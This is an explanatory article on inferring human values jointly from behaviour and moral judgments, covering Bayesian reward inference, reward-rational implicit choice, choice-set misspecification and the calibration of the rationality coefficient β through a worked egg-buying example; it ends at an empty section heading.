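# Inferring human values jointly from what people do and what they judge right

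## Conduct and verdicts as two kinds of evidence about values

Joint inference of values means estimating what a person cares about from several kinds of evidence at once, mainly what they do and what they judge to be right. Psychologists, econometricians and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have each built methods for it. These methods all assume that people have values nobody can observe directly, and that both acts and judgments are imperfect signs of those values. A researcher who specifies how often each kind of sign misleads can then use ordinary probability theory to infer the values from the signs.

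Conduct here means what a person does when the outcome is real, such as buying something, helping someone or showing a robot how to do a task. A verdict is a person's judgment that an act or outcome is right, wrong, better or worse than another. Both can mislead. Shoppers misread labels, buy from habit or run short of money, so a purchase may not reflect what the shopper cares about. The wish to look good distorts verdicts more than conduct. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) traces the worry about socially desirable answers to questionnaires back to the early 1930s. People can also say that hens deserve better without spending the money to shop accordingly. Because conduct and verdicts tend to mislead for different reasons, an observer who has both can in principle learn more than from either alone, though the evidence is hard to interpret when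 the two conflict.

### Nora's eggs

Take a shopper called Nora, who can buy free-range eggs for €2 more than eggs from caged hens. She buys the cage eggs eight times in ten. She also says that buying them is wrong, meaning that saving €2 does not justify it.

Nora is invented, but many people resemble her. In 2008, 63% of California's voters backed a ban on small cages for laying hens, when 90 to 95% of the eggs Californians bought came from such cages. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk gives these figures in *Why don't people vote like they shop*. Voters and shoppers are not quite the same people, and statewide totals don't show who bought what. But cage-free eggs were so scarce that most supporters of the ban were probably buying mainly cage eggs, even if supporters bought all the cage-free ones.

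Economists call this the vote-buy gap. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025) combined voting records with data on egg purchases and found that the gap depends on the price difference between the two kinds of egg and on how concern for animal welfare varies among consumers. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, studied the gap in a laboratory, where people chose among real snacks, some containing eggs from caged hens, with real money at stake. One possible explanation is that some shoppers believe their eggs are already cage-free. If Nora had misread the labels that way, her purchases would be weak evidence of how much she cares about hens.

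Suppose there are only two hypotheses about how much Nora values free-range eggs. Under high concern, they are worth €3 more to her than cage eggs, and under low concern, €1 more. The amount covers all her objections to cage eggs, whether to how the hens live or to the taste. An observer who knows nothing else about her treats the two hypotheses as equally likely. Practical methods consider many possible values instead of two, but the reasoning is the same.

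### From signs to probabilities

A reward function is a numerical stand-in for a person's values: it gives a score to each course of events. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as high a score as it can. For Nora the scores can be in euros. Set the score of buying cage eggs at zero. Free-range eggs then score their extra worth minus their extra price:

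High concern: 3 − 2 = +1. Low concern: 1 − 2 = −1.

A shopper who never made mistakes would buy free-range eggs every time if her concern were high, and never if it were low. Nora bought eight boxes of cage eggs and two of free-range, so a model that assumed she never made mistakes would rule out both hypotheses. The model therefore has to let people depart from their own values some of the time and specify how often they do.

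That number is the likelihood, the probability that a model gives to an observed act or statement if a given reward function is the true one. Suppose, for illustration, that shoppers with low concern pick the cage eggs on 73% of their trips and shoppers with high concern on 27%:

P(cage | low) = 0.73. P(cage | high) = 0.27.

The upright bar reads "given". A likelihood is easy to mistake for the probability of the hypothesis itself, which is a different thing. The 0.73 describes how often low-concern shoppers buy cage eggs; it does not yet give the chance that Nora is one of them. (The two figures add up to one only because the example is symmetrical. They need not.)

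To get from one to the other, the observer also needs a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence comes in. In Nora's case it is even:

P(low) = P(high) = 0.5.

Bayes' rule combines the two. Multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one. The result is the posterior, the probabilities of the candidate reward functions after the observer has counted the evidence. After one purchase of cage eggs:

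P(low | cage) = (0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73.

Low concern is now more likely than high concern. This conclusion also depends on the prior. An observer who began 80% sure of high concern would still be about 60% sure of it after the same purchase.

The observer updates on a verdict in the same way. Suppose people with high concern would call the purchase wrong with probability 0.73, and people with low concern with probability 0.27. The posterior from the purchase is now the prior for the verdict, so multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.27 × 0.73 for high concern and 0.73 × 0.27 for low concern. The purchase and the verdict are equally reliable evidence for opposite conclusions, so they cancel and the observer returns to even odds.

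However, the two kinds of evidence may not be equally reliable. If people with high concern would call the purchase wrong 90% of the time and people with low concern only 10% of the time, the same purchase and verdict imply a 77% probability that Nora has high concern. This result differs only because we changed our assumption about how much her words reveal, and her words and purchases alone don't settle which assumption is right. Such assumptions account for much of the difficulty of joint inference, and the arithmetic accounts for very little.

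### Three lines of work

The oldest of the three lines began in social psychology, with studies in which people's stated attitudes did not match their conduct. In a study published in 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, and nearly every hotel and restaurant served them courteously. He then wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and almost all the replies were negative. However, the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who had served the couple, a well-known flaw that Ajzen and colleagues report. Stephen Corey avoided this flaw in a 1937 study. He measured students' attitudes to cheating, let the same students mark their own tests, and found virtually no correlation between their attitudes and their cheating.

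By the late 1960s there were at least 45 studies of this kind. Allan Wicker reviewed the evidence in 1969 and found that correlations between attitudes and behavior rarely exceeded 0.30. He also doubted that people have stable underlying attitudes that influence both what they say and what they do. If Wicker was right, joint inference has nothing to infer, because words and deeds are not evidence of the same underlying thing.

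In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that statements and acts express the same disposition, and that they differ because some expressions of it are harder than others. On that view, a gap between word and deed does not by itself refute a common source. The proposal was then mostly neglected for decades. Kaiser and Wilson (2019) recount in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* that even Campbell thought it circular to infer an attitude from someone's behavior and then explain the behavior by the attitude. Their remedy is to estimate the attitude from one set of responses and test it on another. The same precaution suits any method that infers values from conduct.

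Transport researchers, who approached the problem from a more practical side, distinguish revealed preferences, inferred from real choices, from stated preferences, inferred from answers to questions. Morikawa's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Incorporating stated preference data in travel demand analysis* (1989), is an early example of this work. *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990) presented a way to estimate one model from both sources. It used commuters' choices of transport to show that stated intentions have predictive value once the analyst corrects their biases and errors.

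A railway study shows why it helps to combine evidence from what people do with evidence from what they say. The operator ran 26 trains a day between two districts. Four had high-grade carriages and were always full, and the operator wanted to know how many bus and car travelers would switch if it upgraded more trains. Past trips could not answer that because the upgraded service hardly existed yet. Travel time and cost also often rise and fall together in real trips, so an analyst cannot tell which of them drove a traveler's choice. A survey can vary the two separately and describe trains that nobody has built, but people may not do what they tell an interviewer. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada's *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* combines the two sources by assuming that travelers make the same trade-offs in both settings, while allowing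 each source its own level of random error.

AI research on inferring values began with conduct alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behavior that scores well on it, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) gave algorithms for doing this. It also pointed out that many different reward functions fit the same behavior, a problem the field still faces. A function that gives every outcome the same score, for example, fits any behavior. In a less extreme case, a shopper who never makes mistakes buys cage eggs ten times out of ten at Nora's prices. That shopper would make the same purchases whether free-range eggs were worth an extra €1.90 to them or nothing extra.

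A second limit of demonstrations is that people cannot demonstrate everything they can recognize. Few could steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip by hand, but most could tell a good backflip from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this difference in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. The program fitted a reward function to these choices and trained itself to score well on it. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. These comparisons are verdicts rather than conduct, but they are still evidence about what people value.

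Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) combined the two kinds of evidence in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They proposed treating demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections, spoken instructions and switching a robot off as choices that roughly maximize one reward function. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes this idea as an overarching formalism for many types of feedback, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to model demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching off.

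Nora's verdict differs somewhat from everything on that list. "Avoid the rug", one of the instructions that Jeon and colleagues consider, is about what a robot should do, and a comparison of two clips is about which backflip looks better. Nora is judging her own behavior, and people can sincerely think they ought to do what they regularly fail to do. The method extends naturally to treating her remark as one more noisy reading of the quantity that drives her shopping, but that assumption may well be false.

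### The two questions

Nora's case therefore raises two questions. The first is how to combine both kinds of evidence in a single model. The model needs a likelihood for each act and each statement, an estimate of how noisy each source is, and an assumption about whether ten trips to the shop are ten pieces of evidence or one habit seen ten times. These problems are technical but not easy, and all three lines of work can help with them.

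The other question is which kind of evidence should prevail when conduct and verdicts disagree on a moral matter. Better measurement may not settle it. Suppose both kinds of evidence are accurate, so that €2 really does outweigh the hens for Nora when she is at the shelf, and on reflection she really does think it should not. Her verdict is then an endorsement, meaning a judgment she stands by after thinking it over, including thinking about her own habits. A model would have no error to remove by averaging the two, because she does show low concern for the hens when she shops and does endorse high concern for them.

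What to do then depends partly on what the estimate is for. Morikawa and colleagues wanted to know what travelers would do, so they forecast with the model of actual trips, helped by the survey answers. A supermarket planning its egg orders has the same reason to follow Nora's conduct. Someone who shops for Nora is in a different position. If they buy cage eggs, she gets what she usually picks but believes to be wrong. If they buy free-range eggs, they spend €2 of her money that she declines to spend eight times in ten.

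## Writing a probability model for each act or statement

The likelihoods in Nora's case, 73% and 27%, have so far been assumed. Inferring values from conduct and verdicts requires a way to get such figures for any act or statement. The most general method in AI is reward-rational implicit choice. Jeon and colleagues propose treating acts and statements as choices that roughly maximize a reward function. The choice is often implicit, meaning that nobody has written down the options.

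### Options, grounding and error

The choice set contains the options the analyst assumes the person was choosing among. For Nora at the shelf, these are the two boxes of eggs. For someone showing a robot how to cross a room, they are all the routes that person could have shown.

The grounding function translates each option into the courses of events it stands for. This is necessary because reward functions score courses of events, and much of what people do or say is not one. For example, a reward function can't directly score the sentence "Do not go over the water", so the analyst translates the sentence into routes a robot might take and scores those. If an option stands for several courses of events, its score is the average of their scores. For a purchase, the translation is trivial because each box stands for taking that box home at its price.

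The rationality coefficient, β, describes how reliably the person's choices follow the scores. The probability of an option is then

P(option) = exp(β × its score) ÷ the sum of exp(β × score) over all options in the choice set.

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, so each extra point of score multiplies an option's weight by the same factor. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows they pick the best option more reliably, and in the limit a choice becomes a hard constraint that no other option can score higher than the one they took. The formula is named after the physicist Boltzmann, and psychologists and economists have used it for decades.

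With scores in euros and β = 1, it gives the figures for Nora. Cage eggs score 0, and free-range eggs score +1 under high concern and −1 under low concern:

P(free-range | high) = e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 ÷ 3.718 = 0.73.

P(free-range | low) = e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e⁰) = 0.368 ÷ 1.368 = 0.27.

Words and purchases may need different values of β, but for now both get 1.

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", meaning they settle for something good enough instead of searching for the best. They assume that such a person's average score falls short of the best available score by a fixed amount. When Nora chooses between two boxes of eggs, this shortfall determines how often she picks the wrong one. Each mistake costs her €1, so if she loses 27 cents a trip on average, she must be picking the wrong box 27% of the time. With three or more options,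 many patterns of error have the same average shortfall, since a person could make small mistakes often or a big one now and then. Jeon and colleagues choose the pattern with the highest entropy, because it adds no information beyond the average shortfall. That pattern is the Boltzmann formula, and a smaller shortfall corresponds to a larger β.

This makes the formula a reasonable default for someone who knows only how much a person loses through mistakes on average. But that isn't evidence that people's mistakes follow the formula. A shopper who misreads a label will probably misread it the same way next week, whereas random errors would vary.

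The formula's predictions also depend on how the analyst counts the options, which is a known oddity. Suppose the shop starts to stock a second brand of cage eggs, identical to the first except for its name. The formula now gives a high-concern shopper a 58% chance of buying free-range, down from 73%, though nothing she cares about has changed.

### How the recipe handles different kinds of feedback

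Jeon and colleagues illustrate the recipe with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. The simplest evidence is a comparison, in which someone sees two routes, one across the rug and one around it, and picks the one around it. The two routes are the choice set, and each represents only itself. The choice is evidence that crossing the rug is bad. It doesn't show how much the goal matters, because both routes end there.

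The recipe treats a demonstration as a choice from every route the person could have shown, even though the person only steers the robot around the rug to the goal. A demonstration is therefore more informative than a comparison, because the robot learns at once about all the routes the person passed over, including those that crossed the rug, grazed its edge or never reached the goal. It is also riskier, because nobody has checked that the person could have shown those routes or even thought of them.

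Suppose someone pushes a robot arm while it is moving. The options are all the pushes the person could have given. A push changes the arm's position at only one moment, so the grounding function has to map it to the full path the person wanted. One rule keeps the start and end of the path fixed, moves the arm to where the person pushed it, and bends the rest of the path smoothly to fit. The push then counts as choosing this path over the paths other pushes would have produced.

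A person who can switch a robot off chooses between pressing the button and leaving it alone. Leaving it alone counts as choosing whatever the robot was about to do, and pressing it counts as choosing the robot's movement so far followed by standing still. If the person presses the button, the robot can therefore learn that standing still was probably better than its plan, and it can still use that information after the interruption.

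Experiments have found that people reward and punish robots according to how well the robot does relative to what they expected, so a "+1" from a person should not be treated as the score itself. Jeon and colleagues therefore let a reward stand for what the robot did and a punishment stand for what the person had expected it to do. Under this model, a person can reward a clumsy robot for a route that they would punish a skilled robot for taking.

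| Evidence | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes on show | The route itself |
| Demonstration | Every route the person could show | The route itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could give | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Improvement | The robot's route and the person's better version | The route itself |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Standing still from then on, or the robot's planned route |
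| Instruction | Every instruction the person could give | Any route that obeys it, all equally likely |
| Reward or punishment | Rewarding or punishing | What the robot did, or what the person expected |
| Hand-written reward function | Every reward function the designer could have written | The behavior it produces in the designer's test settings |
| State of a room | Every state people could have left the room in | Any past behavior that leads to that state, all equally likely |

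The last two rows cover evidence that people don't usually think of as feedback. A designer who writes a reward function by hand has checked it only in a few settings, so the robot should treat it as a clue to what the designer wants. If a carpet next to a paved path is spotless, people have probably been avoiding it, which suggests the robot should too. Even a person's choice to press the off button instead of correcting the robot carries information. Jeon and colleagues accept that the recipe will not fit every kind of feedback, and they had to alter some earlier methods slightly to make them fit.

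### Why the unsaid alternatives matter

Instructions are relevant to modeling verdicts because both are expressed in words. "Do not go into the water" permits every dry route, but a robot that took it literally could also obey by standing still forever. A human listener wouldn't do that, because someone who wanted that would have said so.

The formula gives the same result. Suppose the speaker could say either "Stay out of the water" or "Stand still", and wants either a dry crossing or no movement. The outcome the speaker wants scores 2 and anything else scores 0. "Stand still" stands only for no movement, so it scores 2 if the speaker wants no movement and 0 if the speaker wants a dry crossing. "Stay out of the water" stands for either outcome with equal probability, so its average score is 1 whichever the speaker wants.

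The literal meaning of the sentence therefore doesn't help the listener work out which goal the speaker has. But a speaker who wanted no movement had a better sentence available, which scored 2 for that goal and 0 for a dry crossing. At β = 1, a speaker who wants no movement says "Stay out of the water" with probability 0.27, and one who wants a dry crossing says it with probability 0.73. A listener who began with even odds is now 73% sure that the speaker wants a crossing.

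Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation, and Jeon and colleagues point out that their treatment of language is equivalent to a standard model of it, the rational speech acts model. The inference depends on the list of possible sentences. If the speaker had no way to say "Stand still", we could infer nothing from the fact that they didn't say it.

### Three models of a moral verdict

The table contains no moral verdicts. To model one with the same recipe, we decide what else the person could have said and which courses of events each statement stands for. There are at least three plausible ways to do this for Nora's statement that buying cage eggs is wrong, and they give different answers.

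The simplest model treats the verdict as a comparison of two acts. Nora could have said that buying the free-range eggs is better or that buying the cage eggs is better, and each statement stands for the purchase it favors. Her verdict then has the same likelihoods as buying a box of free-range eggs, 0.73 under high concern and 0.27 under low. One verdict raises the probability of high concern from 50% to 73%. The model makes the strong assumptions that Nora judges by the same reward function that drives her shopping, gives the €2 the same weight when she talks as when she pays, and is just as prone to error in both.

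In a second model, her words are a rule about what is permitted. "Buying cage eggs is wrong" permits only the free-range box. "There's nothing wrong with buying cage eggs" permits both boxes, so its score is the average of theirs, which is +0.5 under high concern and −0.5 under low concern. The gap between the two statements is now half a euro instead of one euro. The likelihoods of her verdict become 0.62 and 0.38, and the probability of high concern rises only to 62%. This assumes that Nora chooses her words by how well things would turn out if a listener picked at random among the acts she permits. That seems natural for instructions but rather less so for moral talk, much of which isn't meant to influence what anyone does.

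She might instead be blaming herself, in which case the model for punishment applies and the result depends on what she expected. If she expected to buy cage eggs, as she usually does, then blame and praise both correspond to the same purchase. Her verdict has a probability of 0.5 under both hypotheses, and the observer learns nothing. If she expected to follow her own record, buying free-range eggs two times in ten, the probability of high concern rises to 55%. If by "expected" she means the standard she holds herself to, and that standard is free-range, the probability is 73% again. People use "expect" both for what they predict and for what they demand. The two may often coincide when people judge a robot's performance, but they differ for a person who regularly falls short of their own standards, and moral blame probably has more to do with the demand.

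All three models also assume that wrongness comes in amounts that money can outweigh. If Nora means that nobody should buy cage eggs however much they save, then no finite number of euros describes her view, and both hypotheses about her are false. The observer would have to add a hypothesis that rules out cage eggs at any price, which would fit her statements well but her purchases poorly.

### Judging oneself, other people and principles

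So far Nora has been judging her own purchase. She knows what she paid, what she could afford and which boxes she saw, so the observer can reasonably treat her verdict as a judgment of the choice she actually faced. But she may be excusing herself or being too hard on herself.

Suppose Nora says instead that her neighbor was wrong to buy cage eggs. Here the €2 is the neighbor's money. If Nora gives that money no weight, free-range eggs score +3 under high concern and +1 under low concern, so she would condemn the purchase with probability 0.95 or 0.73, respectively. She would probably condemn it either way, so hearing her do so raises the probability of high concern only to 57%. If she cares about the neighbor's money as much as her own, the same statement raises that probability to 73%. An observer who infers values from people's judgments of others therefore needs an assumption about how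 much weight they give to others' costs.

Verdicts on other people can also express a shared norm. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, studied how ordinary people interpret such verdicts. In one of their stories, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who is watching, can ask Bailey to return it. If Casey asks, there may be a norm that people return their trays, or Casey may just want this one returned. Their model represents the norm separately from each person's desires and infers all of them jointly from what Bailey does and what Casey says. In an experiment with 200 Americans, participants thought the norm less likely after Bailey left the tray and more likely again after Casey objected, as the model predicted.

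The experiment was less clear about how norms and desires combine. Tan and Ong tested one version in which norms influence behavior both directly and by changing what people want, one in which norms and desires work independently, and one in which norms work only through desires. Participants' answers to direct questions about norms and desires supported the first version. But in the tray story, that version predicted what participants concluded from the behavior slightly less well than the other two, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.97 and 0.98. In a second story, about littering, it predicted best, with 0.93 against 0.89 and 0.83. These results concern how people infer norms, and don't show that their inferences are correct. Still, separating norms from desires looks useful for Nora's case too. If everyone she knows disapproves of cage eggs, her remark about the neighbor may be evidence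 about her friends as much as about her.

A principle is harder to ground than either kind of verdict on an act, because it doesn't refer to a particular choice. If Nora says that hens should not suffer just to save people money, the observer has to assume which situations she had in mind. If she was thinking of savings that average 50 cents a box, following the principle scores +2.5 under high concern and +0.5 under low concern, and hearing her state it raises the probability of high concern to 60%. If she was thinking of savings that average €2, that probability rises to 73%, as before. She may not have been thinking of eggs at all, and might qualify the principle if someone applied it to her shopping.

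### When the choice set is wrong

All of these figures depend on the analyst's guess about the options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper much like Nora. The shop has two packs of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheaper one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

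The same thing can happen with eggs. If the free-range boxes were out of sight, Nora would have bought cage eggs whatever her values, and the purchase is no evidence at all. If she notices the free-range eggs on half her trips, one purchase of cage eggs makes low concern 58% likely instead of 73%. (She does sometimes buy them, so she must notice them on some trips.)

Freedman and colleagues simulated a person showing a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava. The person picked the best route from one choice set while the robot assumed another. The researchers measured the loss as how much worse the robot performed than one that knew the true set. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake, because the mistake often didn't change the robot's beliefs enough to change its behavior. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all the person's options plus a better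 one that the person lacked. The average was 2.06, and the worst single loss 24.7, when the robot's set contained a better option but also left out some of the options the person had.

In the worst cases, the robot learned the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person can show only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot assumes the person was choosing between that route and several shorter ones with less lava, the person seems to have picked the worst route available, and the robot infers that they prefer longer routes and more lava.

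Freedman and colleagues prove that a mistake about the choice set has zero expected loss if the person would pick the same option from either set, and if the robot is as likely to assume set A while the person has set B as the reverse. Under these conditions, a robot that assumes too many options gains on average what a robot that assumes too few would lose. They tentatively advise erring on the side of a large choice set.

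Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. In their example, an inexperienced user steers a robot arm with a joystick and can't avoid spilling most of a cup of coffee. If the robot assumes the user could have kept the cup upright, it infers that the user wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that when people always choose the best option available to them, a robot that overestimates what they can do may become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates it will at worst learn nothing.

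The two recommendations are partly compatible. The worst failures in the lava simulations occurred when the robot's set of options lacked the bad ones that the person had avoided. Jonnavittula and Losey's method includes such options because it compares each demonstration with noisier and simpler versions of itself, which spill more in the coffee example. The recommendations still differ on whether to include better options as well, which should depend on whether the person could have taken them.

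Watching for longer is a slow way to find out which options a person has, because people rarely choose options they dislike. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a user could either tilt the cup or turn it over, at β = 5 there is at most a 29% chance of seeing the cup turned over at least once in 50 demonstrations. If an option never appears, the person may have rejected it or may not have had it.

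The options can also depend on the person's values. Shoppers who care about hens may go to shops with more free-range eggs, so a difference in what is on the shelf can look like a difference in how people choose. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) shows that this dependence can produce any pattern of choice probabilities, even when everyone chooses rationally, and reports strong evidence of it in two transport datasets that researchers commonly use to test models.

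Verdicts have choice sets too. If an interviewer asks Nora whether buying cage eggs is "wrong" or "acceptable", she can't say that it is slightly wrong but worth the €2. She may pick "wrong" because it is closer to her view. An observer who thinks she could have said anything will then infer a stronger objection than she has.

### When a motive is missing

Even with the right options, the list of candidate values may leave something out. Suppose Nora has high concern for hens but also a habit of reaching for the same box, and she would pay €2 to avoid breaking it. Free-range eggs then score 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, the same as for a shopper with low concern and no such habit. A model with no term for habit will attribute her purchases to low concern. A model can also overestimate her concern. If Nora has low concern but values the approval she gets for calling cage eggs wrong at €2, calling them wrong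 scores −1 + 2 = +1, and a model with no term for approval will attribute her statement to high concern.

*Inferring Hidden Motives*, by Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, illustrates how much a missing motive can matter. Their Utility Bayesian Model describes an observer who watches someone make choices that affect another person. The observer starts with probabilities for how much the chooser cares about each motive and updates them after every choice, with the same exponential formula serving as the likelihood. In the first experiment, 83 people predicted the choices of four programmed players. The model matched their predictions more closely than over 15,000 alternatives did that sorted players into a few fixed types.

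In a second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing between two ways of allocating points to themselves and another participant, and predicting what others would choose. The payoffs varied at random over 625 combinations, which makes it possible to distinguish generosity from a dislike of inequality. In the usual version of this game, the two can't be told apart because people divide a fixed sum, so giving more to the other person also narrows the gap between them.

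Stanley and colleagues fitted 526 formulas to the results and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes both bad predictions and extra parameters. A difference of 10 points is conventionally considered decisive. The best formula had separate terms for the chooser's own payoff, the other person's payoff, being behind the other person and being ahead of them. Removing the term for the other person's payoff worsened the score by about 442 points. The formula could still produce estimates without that term, but their meaning changed because the two inequality terms absorbed the effect of the missing one. Someone who enjoys hurting others would then appear to be merely very competitive.

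A missing term may have distorted earlier findings. Most earlier studies found that people mind being behind more than being ahead, but Stanley and colleagues found the reverse in about two thirds of their participants. They attribute part of the older result to experiments and formulas that left no room for altruism. The choice of formula could also affect their own estimates. When they allowed a second formula, which measures payoffs as gains and losses around a midpoint, it described 37 of the 73 participants better than the formula that fit best overall. They also suggest, but have not built, the same kind of model for judgments of moral responsibility, which would let an observer infer how a person assigns responsibility from whom that person blames.

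Robots make the same mistake when people physically correct them. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it farther from her. The robot's model of what people care about includes distance from the table but not distance from her, so a standard method infers that she wants the arm closer to the table.

Keeping track of the robot's uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains that such methods compare the hypotheses with each other but never check whether any of them is correct. Suppose the shop one day sells free-range eggs for €2 less than cage eggs, and Nora buys the cage eggs anyway. The model gives this a probability of 5% under low concern and less than 1% under high concern. Bayes'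 rule then makes low concern 88% likely, although under both hypotheses she would almost certainly have bought the other box. Nora may have picked up her usual box out of habit, or she may not have seen the offer. Both robotics papers propose checking how well the available hypotheses explain what the person did, and learning less from it when none of them explains it well.

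## Setting how noisy each source is

So far we have set β to 1 for both Nora's words and her purchases. Nothing she said or bought requires this choice, and a different pair of βs can reverse the conclusion about her.

The effect of β is easiest to see in odds. The odds of high concern are its probability divided by the probability of low concern, so an observer who starts with no evidence has odds of 1. A purchase of free-range eggs multiplies the odds by

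P(free-range | high) ÷ P(free-range | low) = exp(β),

and a purchase of cage eggs divides them by the same number. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each free-range box adds β to the log odds and each cage box subtracts β. Nora bought two free-range boxes and eight cage boxes. Her verdict, if it works like a comparison of the two purchases, adds a β of its own. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so

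log odds of high concern = β(verdict) − 6 × β(purchase).

With both coefficients at 1, the log odds of high concern are −5, a probability of 0.7%. With a coefficient of 3 for the verdict and 0.25 for purchases, the log odds are +1.5, a probability of 82%. The second pair describes people who say what they think but shop carelessly. A shopper with high concern would call the purchase wrong 95% of the time but buy free-range eggs only 56% of the time.

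β therefore acts as the weight of a source. Nora's verdict prevails only if its coefficient is more than six times that of a purchase. The threshold depends on how the observer models her words. If they are a rule about what is permitted, the verdict adds only half its β and the threshold doubles to twelve. It also doubles if she shops in the same way for another ten trips, assuming that each trip is a separate piece of evidence.

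### Fitting β when the goal is known

Most early work on learning rewards from people set β to 1, or to some other constant, for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked whether this matters. They calibrated β by giving a person a known reward function, watching what the person did with it, and choosing the β that made those actions most probable. If an experimenter paid Nora to make the free-range box €1 better for her, and she picked it nine times in ten, the best-fitting β would be the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2.

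They first tested this on simulated people moving around a grid of colored tiles, where the reward function sets what each color is worth. The program received 20 pieces of calibration feedback, five for each of four known reward functions, and then inferred an unknown reward function from five more. When the simulated person was very noisy, a fitted β worked much better than a default of 1 and about as well as the true β. When the person was more reliable than the default implied, using the default did little harm.

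Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with three propositions. The first is that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits their choices best whatever β the robot assumes. Strictly, a reward function with a wider gap between the options can fit even better. If free-range eggs are worth €3 to Nora, each free-range purchase is even more probable under the hypothesis that they are worth €10. But the proposition holds for the original two hypotheses about her, because every correct choice favors the true one at any positive β, though less strongly when β is low.

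The second proposition is that a robot becomes more confident as its assumed β rises. The third is that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. If the choice falls short of the best option by some amount, its probability is at most exp(−β × shortfall). Suppose Nora has high concern and picks up cage eggs by mistake, a shortfall of €1. If the assumed β is 5, an observer who began with even odds would be 99.3% sure of the wrong hypothesis after seeing her take that one box.

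They advise erring on the low side when β is uncertain. However, they measured success mainly by how well a robot would perform if it acted on the inferred reward function. When they measured how far the inferred values were from the true ones, underestimating β did harm.

The advice is also less safe when two sources conflict, because lowering the weight of one raises the relative weight of the other. Suppose the right coefficient is 1 for both Nora's words and her purchases, but a cautious observer uses 0.1 for purchases. The probability of high concern then rises from 0.7% to 60%. If the observer lowers both coefficients to 0.1, their relative weight stays the same and the observer only becomes less certain. The probability rises to 38%, so low concern is still more likely.

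### Errors that lean one way

β describes random error, and people also make systematic mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated several kinds and checked whether a fitted β could stand in for a proper model of them. It helped with myopia, where a person gives too little weight to later rewards, and with a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment. For demonstrations by someone with both biases, the average loss was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted one, and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases, on a scale where 0 is the best possible performance and 1 is no better than random.

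Fitting β did not help when the person was optimistic, meaning that they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A β fitted on one goal carries over to another for a myopic person, who looks about equally noisy whatever the goal, but an optimist's apparent noise changes with the goal. When the optimism is strong, random error around a goal reproduces the behavior about equally badly for every candidate goal, so the true one doesn't stand out. Extreme myopia also makes the true goal hard to identify, but because all the candidates fit equally well.

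Nora's habit of reaching for the same box could be an error of this kind. If she has high concern but buys cage eggs eight times in ten out of habit, no positive β will make her purchases evidence of high concern. An observer who can adjust only β does best to set it to zero, which means ignoring her purchases.

### Which kind of feedback says most

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when people are reliable (high β), but that comparisons are more informative when people are noisy (low β), even with the same β for both. On Jeon and colleagues' account, demonstrations should be the more informative of the two. Someone choosing almost at random among hundreds of routes will probably demonstrate one that reveals little about what they want. A comparison can offer just two routes that differ in the feature the robot needs to learn about, so even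 a noisy answer is of some use.

A robot that can choose its questions therefore needs β both to decide what to ask and to interpret the answer. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot. A robot that assumed a β of 1 for all three did much worse because it asked the wrong questions.

The study with real people had seven participants, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the marker move six steps a second and continue in its last direction if the participant pressed nothing. Participants could take as long as they liked over comparisons. Fitting β on four of the reward functions improved inference of the fifth from demonstrations (p = 0.02), made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), and helped most when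 the robot chose its own questions (p = 0.0001). The result fits the simulations, but the averages cover 35 trials from only seven people, so the smallest p-value probably overstates how well the result would generalize.

### Later work on β

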